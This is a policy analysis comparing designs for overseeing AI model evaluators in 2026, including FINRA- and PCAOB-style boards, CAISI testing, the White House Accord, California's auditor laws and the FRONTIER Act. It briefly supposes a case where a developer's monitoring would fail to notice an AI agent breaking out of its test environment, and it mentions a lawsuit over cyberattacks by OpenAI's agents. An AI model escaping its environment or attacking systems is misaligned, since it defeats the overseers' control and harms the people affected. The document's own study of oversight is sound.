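Three authors at or writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, accept the FINRA model in principle but would split it up. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, include a former chief AI officer of the NSA and a former chief AI adviser of NIST. They want different organisations to handle three jobs, with separate money:

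- **Specifications** define what "safe" and "tested" mean. No money from AI companies should pay for this work.
- **Shared tools** let different evaluators run comparable tests. Developers could fund and help build them through an engineering body such as MLCommons.
- **Evaluation** would go to institutions with a record of serving the public, such as the research organisation RAND for national security and the Center for Democracy and Technology for civil rights.

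The reason given for the split is that a board may not stay balanced. FINRA's public governors must outnumber its industry ones, but the public governors can acquire new interests and drift from the public's priorities. If industry money never reached the people writing the specifications, the board's make-up would matter less.

This would remove the most obvious way for developers to lower the pass mark, but they could still lower it through the shared tools. A test tool determines, for example, how many attempts a model gets and what software it can use. Zero Energy would have given a different result if the range had allowed each model only an hour. So whoever writes the specifications would also need the expertise to inspect the tools and the right to reject them.

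Nguyen and colleagues deal better with access. They propose putting several years of funding and access to models, including unreleased ones, into one agreement, so that a developer could not quietly withdraw either after a bad report. METR has no such protection at Anthropic. A developer could still refuse to renew the agreement, so a legal duty would be safer.

They also consider secrecy more carefully than Hassabis does. A body with early access to every developer's models would attract foreign spies, and some of its findings would be useful to an enemy. They suggest publishing ratings, giving confidential findings to the developer, and classifying only the details of dangerous abilities. A small group from the intelligence agencies could advise on threats but should not write the tests. Allied governments would get seats, since Brussels or Seoul would have little reason to trust a body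 that American companies paid for.

They prefer certifying a developer's processes, with continuous monitoring, to certifying a single model on a single date, which suits models that change every few weeks. But the PIP scandal is a warning about certifying procedures, so the monitoring would have to examine the models themselves, not just confirm that the developer followed the procedure.

Separation does not stop an evaluator from being careless. To prevent that, Nguyen and colleagues rely on choosing reputable institutions and building a profession with stable careers and conflict-of-interest rules. They do not name anyone who could punish RAND, or a less famous evaluator, for poor work.

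### What an auditor of auditors does

Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors" for AI that could revoke an auditor's accreditation, a power that a similar body already has in accounting. The non-profit would draft the standards, which they hope would let it keep up with the industry. The government would have the final say over them, which would give them public authority.

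Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002 after Enron's collapse. It is a private non-profit corporation, but the SEC appoints its five members and approves its budget and rules. Public companies pay most of its costs through a levy based on their market value, so a company can't reduce its levy if it dislikes an inspection result. Brokers pay a smaller share.

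The PCAOB controls auditors in three ways:

1. **Registration.** An accounting firm must register before it can audit a company whose shares trade on American markets.
2. **Inspection.** The board inspects firms with more than 100 such clients every year and smaller ones at least every three years. Inspectors pick particular audits, question the staff and read the records of the work. The board publishes the faults it finds in audits, but keeps criticisms of a firm's quality controls secret if the firm corrects them within a year.
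3. **Sanctions.** The board can fine a firm, order it to improve, bar individuals from auditing, and suspend or revoke the firm's registration. A firm can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court.

In 2023, inspectors found at least one serious deficiency in 46% of the audits they reviewed, meaning that the auditor had signed its opinion without enough evidence. The rate fell to 39% in 2024, and from 26% to 20% for the four largest American firms. A deficient audit doesn't mean that the company's accounts were wrong, and the rates are probably higher than for audits in general, since inspectors look for risky cases. But more than 20 years after Congress set up the board, auditors it had registered were still signing opinions they could not support, so registration alone evidently doesn't ensure good work. The inspections do reveal the problem, though, and nobody publishes a comparable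 figure for AI evaluators.

Some of this would transfer well to AI. An evaluator's records are mostly computer logs, so an inspector could check, without access to the model, whether the evaluator ran the tests it reported. The logs would be much less useful for judging whether a more inventive tester would have broken the safeguards. An AI board would therefore also need to repeat some tests itself, and developers would have to let it. It would need auditing standards to inspect against, too. Accountants had these long before 2002, but AI evaluators are only beginning to write them.

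The inspectors would need oversight too. KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms, hired staff from the PCAOB, obtained confidential lists of the audits that the board planned to inspect, and then revised some of its records of finished audits. In 2019 it paid $50 million to settle the SEC's charges over this and over cheating in staff training exams. AI evaluation is a much smaller field, so an AI board would find it harder to avoid hiring from the firms it inspects or losing its staff to them.

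A PCAOB for AI could penalize lax auditors, which is not part of the proposals by Hassabis or by Nguyen and colleagues. Auditors would still have a conflict of interest over fees, as they do in accounting. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard contract terms to make it harder to shop for a friendly auditor, and urge exploring other ways to pay auditors. Congress could also give the board the job of assigning auditors.

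How well this design works also depends on the agency above the board. In 2010 the Supreme Court struck down rules that had protected PCAOB members from dismissal, and the SEC can now remove them at will. In 2025 the board's chair left at the request of the SEC's new chairman, and the House of Representatives voted to abolish the board and give its work to the SEC, but the proposal did not become law. An AI board that answered to the Commerce Department might be no more independent than CAISI was in 2026.

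### CAISI without an intermediary

The simplest design would have CAISI test models and decide which ones developers can release. Sexton compares this with licensed IVOs and thinks either could work, as long as vetting is compulsory.

CAISI's strongest advantage is that developers would not pay it, so they could not look for a more lenient tester. It could also use classified information more easily than a private firm, and it would not have to pass its findings to another body before anyone acted. Sexton points out that neither of the draft IVO bills he examined requires anyone to decide before release whether to block a model.

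One objection to CAISI is that it could be too slow. American regulators can take years to make a decision. In June 2026, for example, the Food and Drug Administration approved a sunscreen ingredient that Europeans and Asians had used for years. Several generations of models would be released during a delay that long. The other danger is political control, which the Fable 5 suspension suggests is serious. IVOs would reduce that danger less than their supporters hope because, as Sexton points out, the commerce secretary would still make the final decision under the current proposal.

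Hadfield objects to simply giving CAISI more money for a different reason. In the Washington Examiner, she argues that nobody yet knows how much testing is enough to call a powerful model safe, and that a private market would develop the missing science faster. Hadfield and Clark doubt that public employees have the incentives to invent such technology. The British institute's Zero Energy test is a good counterexample because it shows that a well-funded government laboratory can innovate, though not that it could supply every test a compulsory system would need.

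The least obvious weakness is that nobody would be well placed to correct CAISI if it wrongly cleared a model. A developer would appeal if its model were wrongly blocked, but it would have no reason to complain if a dangerous model passed, and the public would not know that they had one. Sexton wants decisions to be transparent, time-limited and reversible, which would help once someone had spotted the mistake, but someone outside CAISI would need access to the same model to spot it. Keeping private evaluators for a second opinion would meet that need, but somebody would then have to oversee them.

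Hadfield and Freedman accept in *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance* that private governance cannot replace government in every role. Sexton goes further and argues that CAISI needs at least $100 million a year, nearly seven times its 2026 budget, whether it clears models itself or works alongside IVOs. That seems right, because officials who cannot tell a thorough test from a superficial one cannot judge which evaluators to license.

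## How do the laws and bills of 2026 divide the roles?

American officials differed widely in 2026 over how far the government should vouch for AI auditors. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September, six companies each promised to use an outside auditor, but the government does not check whether the auditor is competent. California will keep a register of AI auditors and designate some of them as independent verification organisations (IVOs). The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill that Congress has not passed, would have a federal official license IVOs and revoke the licences of those that fail.

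| | White House Accord | California's two laws | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in early December 2026 | Voluntary agreement | Signed, with deadlines from 2027 | Bill |
| Who needs an auditor | The six signatories | Nobody | The larger developers |
| What the government checks about the auditor | Nothing | Paperwork for all, expertise for IVOs | Independence, staff and methods of IVOs |
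| What the auditor judges | Whether controls work as the company intended | Whether controls comply with state law; IVOs also assess risks | For the largest developers, whether precautions are adequate |
| What a careless auditor risks | Losing the client | Removal from the register | Loss of an IVO's licence |

### The Accord's auditor needs no qualifications

President Trump signed the Accord with executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes its wording at length. It commits each company to four layers of control:

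1. The company monitors its models during training and use, in areas such as hacking and biological and chemical threats.
2. An internal team checks that the monitoring works.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator checks it again.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

The auditor only has to judge whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what the controls are intended to do. Suppose a company plans to review one in every thousand of its AI agents' actions. An auditor could confirm that it does so without asking whether it should review more.

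The Accord calls for an independent auditor but does not define independence. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord does not establish a government-appointed auditor or a single testing method. According to Mondaq's *Trump’s AI Accord*, the Accord also imposes no penalties, creates no government certification and puts no federal agency in charge of compliance. A company could therefore keep its promise by hiring an accounting firm that had never tested a model. None of the four commitments requires a company to share the auditor's report with the government or the public.

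Trump called the Accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) notes that this seemed to reverse the direction set in June, when the president ordered a system for the government to examine models before release.

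Officials met the companies on 3 December, and Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists the deadlines they set. (The list names SpaceX instead of xAI.) By 31 December 2026, each company should have hired its auditor, formed its internal team and announced a process for putting its controls in place. News reports differ over the 31 January 2027 deadline because it covers two things. The companies committed to having minimum internal standards for their controls by then, and they will "aim" to have an independent board committee meet by the same date to review compliance with the Accord.

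An auditor may therefore arrive a month before the company has standards to audit against. The auditor could help write them, but it would then be auditing its own advice.

The best argument for the Accord is its speed. The companies should have auditors about three months after signing, whereas the FRONTIER Act could take more than a year to produce its first IVO report. The signatories also accepted that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". A year of voluntary audits could show legislators which duties are worth imposing, if the companies publish enough for anyone to compare them.

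### A register for auditors in California

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's two laws on 9 September. AB 1405, by Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, controls who may audit AI, and SB 813, by State Senator Jerry McNerney, creates the IVOs. In CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, Bauer-Kahan says that industry cannot simply "grade its own homework". Neither law requires a developer to hire an auditor, despite the article's headline.

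From 1 January 2029, California's AB 1405 allows only registered auditors to sell or carry out audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. To register, an auditor gives the state's Government Operations Agency its business details, its credentials, the laws it audits against, and written procedures that refer to recognised standards (Mondaq, *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*). Registration is a much weaker check than accreditation by UKAS, whose assessors interview staff and watch them work.

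The rules on independence are stricter. An auditor may not take a job if a financial, business or employment interest would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity. It may not evaluate its own earlier work, or assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the client and was responsible for what is being audited. It must keep its reports and supporting documents for ten years. The agency can investigate violations, remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the state's attorney general. The rule on financial interests presumably does not cover the audit fee, since no client could then pay an auditor, so the conflict of interest seen in Gujarat remains.

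Much of the testing that frontier evaluators do would probably fall outside AB 1405. An evaluator that measures how well a model can hack is not checking compliance with a California law unless some law requires that test.

Under SB 813, auditors can apply for the higher status of IVO by showing that they can assess AI risks and choose suitable ways to measure them. An IVO must then report every year on its methods, governance and funding. The main incentive for developers is that, if someone sues them over harm from their model, an IVO's audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Mondaq finds the phrase unclear but thinks courts might count the audit in the developer's favour.

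The Government Operations Agency has to decide who deserves this status. It usually runs the state's technology, purchasing and personnel, and it has no safety institute to judge applicants' methods. It must also try to avoid duplicate work by accepting earlier audits that met substantially similar requirements. These could include ISO 42001 audits, which need not involve testing a model. Accepting earlier audits would save companies money, but the agency would have to look closely at what each one covered.

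Newsom's Executive Order N-9-26, of 18 September, speeds up both laws. SB 813 had given the agency until 1 January 2028 to write its rules for IVOs, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). The order moves this deadline to 1 May 2027. The deadline for the register appears to be 1 December 2027. Mondaq's summary gives both May and December, but Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* gives December.

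### How SB 813 shrank

SB 813 began as a much more ambitious bill. According to the legislative record reproduced by CalMatters, an early version would have had the attorney general designate private bodies, for renewable three-year terms, to certify AI models and withdraw certificates from models that fell short. If a certified model then injured someone or damaged property, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise.

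A later version replaced the certificates with a state commission on AI standards and safety. According to a California Assembly analysis, the commission would have written minimum standards for complying with the law and advanced standards that reflected emerging best practice. The final law has no commission, and the agency will rely on working groups to identify standards.

Removing the presumption of reasonable care was probably wise. Developers would have wanted the certificate for its legal protection even if the audit was poor, much as banks and pension funds needed good credit ratings before 2008. Losing the commission does more harm, because California now has nobody whose main job is to write the standards that auditors need.

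OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the two laws, according to *Newsom's big AI swings put 2028 in focus* (2026), an Axios article in Ya Libnan. The endorsements were easy to give because neither law requires developers to do anything, though this doesn't show that the laws are bad.

### What the governor's experts recommended

Newsom's order also asked for advice by 16 November on stronger measures. TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI* lists the ideas under consideration, including placing IVOs inside developers' laboratories and having them verify the safety documents that developers must file under state law. The agency consulted four outside experts, including Gillian Hadfield, who helped develop the idea of licensed private regulators. The resulting 85-page report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, is dated 16 November, and Newsom released it two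 days later.

The report's proposals would make California's optional system compulsory. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarises the main ones. The state, not the companies, would set baseline standards, and independent testing would continue through a model's training, development and deployment. According to *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* (UA.News), licensed IVOs would turn the standards into test procedures and give regulators their unredacted findings. Officials would then see the kind of evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's public report in November.

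CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the experts also want the state to consider assigning evaluations to auditors itself. At a state Senate hearing in October, Rif Saurous of METR said that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with developers. This is better evidence than Bauer-Kahan's account of what unnamed evaluators had told her, because Saurous works for an evaluator and spoke publicly. The statement is also notable because METR takes no money from developers. State assignment would ease both this pressure and the pressure from fees, because a developer could no longer decline to invite an evaluator back.

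The experts suggest a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay auditors, to help fund CalCompute, a public computing service. This could work against the other proposals, because a surcharge would add more to the price of a thorough audit than to that of a quick one, giving developers a small extra reason to prefer the quick one. A levy on developers' revenue would avoid this.

None of this is binding yet. *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI* (Wolffe, 2026) reports that Newsom said on 1 December he would issue another order the following week so that state agencies could prepare for laws the legislature has not passed. Newsom said that four lawmakers had drafted bills based on the report. McNerney has separately proposed safety standards and compulsory evaluations. A special session would let new laws take effect immediately, but the decision to call one will probably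 fall to the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra. In November, Becerra promised to work quickly with the legislature on "robust standards, independent verification" and the power to shut down models.

### Should CAISI or a new official license auditors?

Two federal proposals assign the licensing of IVOs to different officials. The June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act gave the job to the director of CAISI. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced in July, gives it to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security.

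The change is good for CAISI's neutrality, because CAISI would not be licensing organisations that do the same work as its own testers.

But the new arrangement separates the roles less than it appears to. The commerce secretary, who already heads the department that contains CAISI, would appoint the Under Secretary and decide whether to suspend a model in an emergency. The bill sets no fixed term for the Under Secretary and no limits on dismissal.

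The FRONTIER Act does not mention CAISI. The Under Secretary could form expert panels to advise on licences, and CAISI's staff would be obvious members, but nothing requires the Under Secretary to include them. The bill also authorises no budget for the licensing office. If the office found money to hire specialists, many of the best candidates would already work at CAISI or for the evaluators that need licences.

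The House Science Committee has a separate bill that would give CAISI a basis in statute. A statute would do most for CAISI's neutrality if it protected the director's job, the freedom to publish and the chain of command, all of which officials interfered with in 2026. A statute that only confirmed CAISI's existence would have prevented little of that interference. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act alone, the office that licenses private testers would have a firmer legal basis than the government's own testers.

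### Compliance audits and adequacy assessments

The FRONTIER Act applies to models whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and imposes two kinds of outside check on their developers.

- **A yearly compliance audit** asks whether a developer follows its own published safety framework. It applies to developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years and had revenue of more than $50 million. The auditor needs proven competence but no licence. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result.
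- **A continuing assessment by an IVO** asks whether the framework and the developer's precautions are good enough. It applies only to developers that have spent at least $10 billion on AI development and had revenue of more than $5 billion in the same period.

The Accord covers only something like the first of these. The second is much more valuable, because a developer can follow a weak framework perfectly. It is also much harder to carry out, because the IVO must judge whether the developer has reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh it. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a material risk that a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack by a model acting without human oversight, will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

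Suppose a model would speed up the search for new medicines but slightly raise the chance of an engineered epidemic. A skilled evaluator might estimate both effects, but no test can determine how many cured patients would justify the added risk. Under the definition, private experts would therefore make part of a choice that supporters of IVOs wanted to leave to elected officials. The Under Secretary could reduce this problem by using the power to set minimum requirements for assessments.

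The Under Secretary may raise the computing threshold but not lower it. If developers learn to train dangerous models with less computing power, those models could fall outside the law, and Congress would have to amend it to cover them.

### One adverse finding, step by step

Suppose an IVO discovers that a developer's monitoring would not notice an AI agent breaking out of its test environment. Under section 5 of the FRONTIER Act, the finding would go through these stages:

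1. **Report.** The IVO must report at least every six months. It sends each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot ask for changes before the government sees it.
2. **Reply.** Within 14 days, the developer tells the IVO in writing what it has done, or intends to do, about the recommended fixes.
3. **Opinion.** Within another seven days, the IVO gives the developer a signed opinion on whether those actions are adequate.
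4. **Disclosure.** Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer sends the Under Secretary its response, including the IVO's opinion. It also publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report.
5. **Follow-up.** The Under Secretary can order another assessment to see whether the developer carried out the fixes. If the IVO learns that the developer's account has become inaccurate, it must send a further report within seven days.

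The bill gives the IVO a legal right to see unredacted records, interview staff and examine systems, and the IVO must describe any significant limits on its access. The Under Secretary can demand the supporting evidence and decide whether a public redaction is excessive. METR has none of these rights at Anthropic.

The attorney general, or any state attorney general who opts in, can ask a court to fine a developer up to $1 million a day for refusing access, missing a deadline or misrepresenting what it has done. The weak point is that the list of violations does not include failing to carry out the IVO's recommendations. A developer could comply with section 5 by replying on time that it disagreed with the IVO and would change nothing.

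The government would still know about a refusal, and the public would probably learn of it from the redacted report. The Under Secretary could also add the missing precaution to the minimum requirements for safety frameworks, which developers must meet or face fines under another section. But this would take a new regulation, and the developer could release several models in the meantime.

### If the danger is imminent

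An IVO that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer the matter to the commerce secretary as soon as it can, and within 72 hours at most. The secretary may then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use:

1. The secretary can issue a provisional order on a preliminary judgement. The developer first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too close for that.
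2. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. A provisional order lasts at most 45 days.
3. A final order needs written findings and lasts 90 days. The secretary can renew it only by making a new finding on the current facts.
4. The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington.

Disobeying an order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

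The secretary does not have to act on the referral or even answer it, whereas the Secretary of Transportation must answer the NTSB's recommendations in writing. A similar duty would take little effort and would leave a record of any case in which an IVO warned of a danger and the secretary did nothing.

The process would be much fairer to developers than the letter that took Fable 5 offline. An order would have to describe the danger, the conditions for ending the suspension and any steps the developer could take to fix the problem. The government could not use any other federal power to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. This is close to what Anthropic asked for in June.

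Two gaps remain. The secretary must prepare a technical assessment before making a final finding, but only if the department has already published methods that apply to it. Nothing requires CAISI to write an assessment either.

The other gap is that no court could review a provisional order, except on constitutional grounds, until the secretary issued a final one. A secretary could suspend a model for 45 days, let the order lapse and perhaps never have to defend it before a judge. The suspension of Fable 5 lasted less than three weeks. California's experts propose a similar emergency power, but under their proposal a developer could immediately ask a court for a temporary injunction.

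### How an IVO could lose its licence

An applicant for a licence must submit a plan covering its test methods, how it will keep them up to date, its staff's qualifications and any subcontractors. The Under Secretary must find that every part of the plan is adequate and that the applicant is independent of the AI industry. Subcontracting would let a small specialist in biological risks contribute without running a whole assessment, but the IVO that hired it would remain responsible for its work.

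The Under Secretary must revoke a licence on finding any of the following:

- The IVO's plan is materially misleading or inaccurate.
- The IVO has departed from its plan in a way that seriously impairs its work.
- A change has compromised its independence from the industry.
- Models it verified have not reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level.
- New technology has made its methods obsolete.
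- It has not met its duties under section 5.

An IVO does not lose its licence on the ground about verified models if it identified the weakness, recommended adequate fixes, and can show that the failure happened because the developer ignored them. This exception gives IVOs a good reason to report weaknesses in writing, and partly offsets their wish to please the developer. It could also encourage them to list every weakness they can think of, which would make the serious ones harder to spot.

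Somebody still has to discover that the IVO was wrong, and the bill lets the Under Secretary order a new assessment to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings. Unlike the random re-tests in Gujarat, these would happen only when the Under Secretary chose to order them, which might be never. Another IVO might also have to do the re-test, and it could be reluctant to embarrass a competitor that might later check its own reports.

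Compulsory revocation may also be too blunt. Few IVOs could assess the largest developers, so the Under Secretary has a reason to avoid a finding that would remove one of those IVOs. The regulations could add milder corrective measures, but the bill sets no fines for IVOs, even for knowingly misrepresenting a finding.

### Why a victim could hardly ever sue an IVO

An IVO that held a licence when it assessed a model would be immune from almost every lawsuit if the model caused a catastrophe. The one exception is for death or serious physical injury that the IVO caused through wilful misconduct. The plaintiff would have to prove this by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases. An IVO that followed the law and the Under Secretary's guidance could not be found to have committed wilful misconduct.

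The bill borrows its definition of wilful misconduct from the law that protects makers of vaccines and other treatments in a public health emergency. Even extreme carelessness does not meet that definition. The exception also leaves out financial loss. If an IVO knowingly approved useless safeguards and criminals then used the model to cause banks $2 billion in financial losses, the banks could not sue the IVO for those losses.

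There is a reasonable argument for giving evaluators some protection from lawsuits. Many are small non-profits, and one lawsuit over a billion-dollar attack would bankrupt any of them. Without protection, competent evaluators might refuse the work and leave it to firms with better lawyers. Developers would get no immunity from lawsuits like the one California's attorney general filed against OpenAI in November, which seeks to hold the company responsible for cyberattacks by its agents.

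But the bill shields evaluators much more than it needs to. A cap on damages, or immunity for honest mistakes but not for gross negligence, would protect small evaluators and still leave them partly liable. Unlike boiler insurers, IVOs would not pay for the disasters they missed, so the FRONTIER Act relies on the threat of losing a licence to keep them careful. That threat depends on an official whom the commerce secretary can dismiss at will.

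### What would happen to the state laws?

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing their own duties on AI developers for catastrophic risk disclosure, third-party audits and incident reports. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office says this targets laws such as California's SB 53, which makes developers publish safety frameworks, and similar measures in New York and Illinois.

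California's two auditor laws might survive federal pre-emption, since AB 1405 regulates auditors and SB 813 is optional. Pre-emption would block the compulsory verification that Newsom's experts recommended, as well as a Massachusetts Senate bill that requires independent evaluations of the models themselves every four months. Ya Libnan reports that Anthropic has backed the Massachusetts bill and that OpenAI has backed a narrower version. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argues that California's choices in implementing SB 53 will affect AI governance across the United States and abroad. Pre-emption would end much of that influence.

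One strong argument for a single federal system is that, with so few qualified evaluators, it would be wasteful for several states to demand separate audits of the same model. State attorneys general who opted in would still have a role, since they could receive IVOs' reports and sue developers.

But the timing creates a serious risk. The ban on state laws would apply as soon as the bill became law, while developers would not need an IVO until a year after the Under Secretary licensed the first one able to take on the work. An Under Secretary who never licensed anybody could therefore block state verification without replacing it with a federal system. The largest developers would still face yearly compliance audits, but nobody outside these companies would have to judge whether their precautions were adequate. Congress could prevent this by delaying the ban until the first IVO had started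 work.

If the bill does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it lapses and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

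## What does an institute gain in neutrality and lose in control when others issue the verdict?

Under the FRONTIER Act, private auditors would judge developers' precautions and a federal official would judge the auditors. A safety institute that accredited auditors in a similar way would gain neutrality, because it would have no direct stake in a verdict that another organisation issued. It would lose the power to decide whether a particular model passed, but it would still influence verdicts in general by deciding who was fit to issue them.

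An institute gains less neutrality than it appears to when others issue the verdict, because accreditation gives it a stake in the evaluators' success. If it has declared five auditing firms competent, it will be embarrassed if one of them passes a dangerous model. It may therefore be too lenient with those firms, even if it treats OpenAI and Anthropic alike.

An institute that stopped testing models would also lose knowledge, as the FAA did when it relied on Boeing's engineers. Stein and colleagues warn that companies with inside access learn the most but may not share what they learn, as happened with oil companies' research on climate change. They recommend giving public bodies the right to see information held by auditors as well as by developers.

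### Do people trust a body more if it keeps its distance?

A body is perceived as neutral if companies, the public and other governments believe it has no stake in the verdict, and it is actually neutral if that belief is true. An accreditor could quietly favour one auditor for years while appearing neutral, and developers whose models failed a government test could see the tester as biased even if it was fair.

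Distance from verdicts probably helps actual neutrality, but there is little evidence that it also makes people trust the body more.

The closest survey figures do not measure whether people trust a verdict more when an institute leaves it to others. Biometric Update reports a survey finding, cited by BSI, that 67% of business leaders would trust AI tools more if an external organisation validated them. BSI sells such validation, and the question was about having an outside check, not about who backs the organisation providing it. Jefferson Public Radio cites a Carnegie Endowment survey in which roughly three in four Californians wanted the government to require testing of advanced models, but they might be just as happy for the government to do the testing itself.

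CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* describes the British institute as respected in both Washington and Brussels, although it cannot impose decisions on companies or governments. This is some evidence that a body can earn trust without such powers. But CEPA attributes the strength of the American partnership to Britain's place in the Five Eyes intelligence network. The institute also earned much of its reputation by testing models, which it would have to stop doing if it became an accreditor.

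Fathom says the public doubts that government or industry, alone or together, can create and enforce rules for AI. It concludes that independent bodies should verify companies under government authorisation. But if the public distrusts both government and industry, it may not trust an auditor that a company pays and a government approves.

People may trust a government body more when it accredits auditors than when it tests or certifies models itself, but this is a plausible guess that nobody has properly tested. A proper experiment would show people the same report about the same model and vary only whether a government body had tested the model, certified it or accredited the auditor.

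### The levers an accreditor can keep

An accreditor can keep partial control through some of the following powers, listed from weakest to strongest.

| Lever | What happens to a wrong certificate | Cost to neutrality |
|---|---|---|
| Setting criteria | Nothing, though better criteria may prevent the next one | Low, since the same criteria apply to every developer |
| Watching audits | Nothing, unless the auditor corrects itself in time | Low, since the observer judges the auditor's work |
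| Re-testing | The institute may discover the error | Moderate, since the institute forms its own view of the model |
| Suspending the auditor | It stands, but customers may doubt it | Moderate, since the institute can end a firm's business |
| Overturning the certificate | It lapses | High, since the institute has the last word |

Criteria can still favour some auditors over others. A rule that every auditor must have 50 staff would suit large accounting firms and exclude most specialists. Established auditors such as BSI gain from strict entry requirements. Desai (2026) fairly asks in *Schellman CEO* who audits the AI auditors under the White House Accord, but also runs a firm that sells accredited AI assurance.

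At least one accreditor already watches audits of AI agents. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) owns AIUC-1, a private standard for these agents, and accredits the firms that audit against it. Sensiba (2026), an accounting firm, announced in November that it had moved from provisional to full accreditation after AIUC watched it audit Cresta, a customer-service platform. A Sensiba partner called Cresta an "ideal client". Watching has a weakness, because a cooperative client and an attentive observer show an auditor at its best. AIUC is also involved in the verdict, since it runs part of the testing itself, including thousands of hostile prompts, before a company can get a certificate.

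### What Medicare's re-tests found

The best figures on re-testing come from Medicare, the American public health insurance programme for older people. Hospitals must meet federal safety conditions to take part, and in 2019, 82% of them showed that they met the conditions by passing a private organisation's inspection. The industry calls these organisations accreditors, but their work is closer to an AI auditor's because they inspect hospitals. A government agency, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), oversees them.

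In the re-tests described in CMS's *FY 2022 Report to Congress (RTC)* (2025), state inspectors examined hospitals again within 60 days of a private inspection, without knowing what the private inspectors had found. In the 2019 fiscal year they visited 99 hospitals, about 7% of those that private organisations had inspected, and found serious deficiencies at 48. The private inspectors had missed at least one serious deficiency at 42 of those 48.

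The private inspectors missed something serious at 42 of 99 hospitals, which is a poor record, but these numbers make them look somewhat worse than they were. An inspector who found four of five serious problems still counted as having missed one, and some faults may have appeared between the visits. CMS cautions that a high rate doesn't necessarily mean unsatisfactory work. The rate also depends on what there is to find. It was only 8% for home health agencies, which treat patients at home and so have no hospital building that could fail a fire inspection.

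CMS could not have learned this from the scores it was giving the private organisations at the time. It measured, for example, whether their letters to hospitals contained the required information and whether they reported their inspections accurately. From 2017 to 2019, average scores ranged from 85% to 99% on the five measures that CMS later retired because results were consistently high. CMS has since recognised that these measures were administrative and did not assess the inspections. An AI institute could easily make the same mistake, because checking that an auditor filed its report on time is much simpler than checking that the report was right.

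CMS is now moving from re-inspecting hospitals to observing private inspectors at work. In a 2019 pilot, observers accompanied the inspectors on 30 inspections and scored their skill and knowledge. CMS stopped the ordinary re-inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and resumed an improved version of the pilot in the 2024 fiscal year. Observation spares the hospital a second inspection, but it will make it harder for CMS to learn what inspectors miss when they aren't being observed.

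Re-tests also need consequences. The GAO, Congress's audit office, put its conclusion in the title of a 2004 report, *CMS Needs Additional Authority to Adequately Oversee Patient Safety in Hospitals*. CMS can act directly against a hospital when a re-test finds a serious deficiency. The hospital loses the status its private inspection gave it, and the state supervises it until it complies. If that takes too long, CMS removes it from Medicare.

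### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose private auditors assess 40 AI systems a year, ten of which should fail. The auditors fail seven of those ten and pass the other three, so 33 systems pass in total.

The institute re-tests a random quarter of the passes, or about eight. If it detects 90% of the wrong passes it re-tests, it catches an average of about 0.7 of the three wrong passes each year (3 × ¼ × 0.9), and the other 2.3 stand.

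The institute has a 53% chance of catching at least one of the auditors' three mistakes each year. In almost half of all years, it would find nothing wrong and could easily conclude that the auditors had made no mistakes.

| What the institute does | Tests it runs | Wrong passes it catches | Wrong certificates that stand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-tests 8 at random, can only suspend auditors | 8 | 0.7 | 3 |
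| Re-tests 8 at random, can overturn certificates | 8 | 0.7 | 2.3 |
| Re-tests 8 chosen by risk, can overturn certificates | 8 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Re-tests every pass, can overturn certificates | 33 | 2.7 | 0.3 |
| Runs all 40 tests itself, with no private auditors | 40 | Not applicable | 1 |

With eight random re-tests, the power to overturn certificates removes only 0.7 wrong certificates a year. The threat of a re-test and a suspension would do more good if it made auditors careful enough to avoid just one of their three mistakes. The re-tests in Gujarat suggest that such a threat can work, although the researchers there combined it with other changes.

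Choosing re-tests by risk helps more. Suppose the institute can identify the 11 riskiest passes, perhaps those where the auditor was new, the developer restricted access or the model was much more capable than its predecessor, and that two of the three wrong passes are among them. If the institute takes all eight re-tests from this group, it catches 1.3 wrong passes on average, and its chance of catching at least one rises to 90%.

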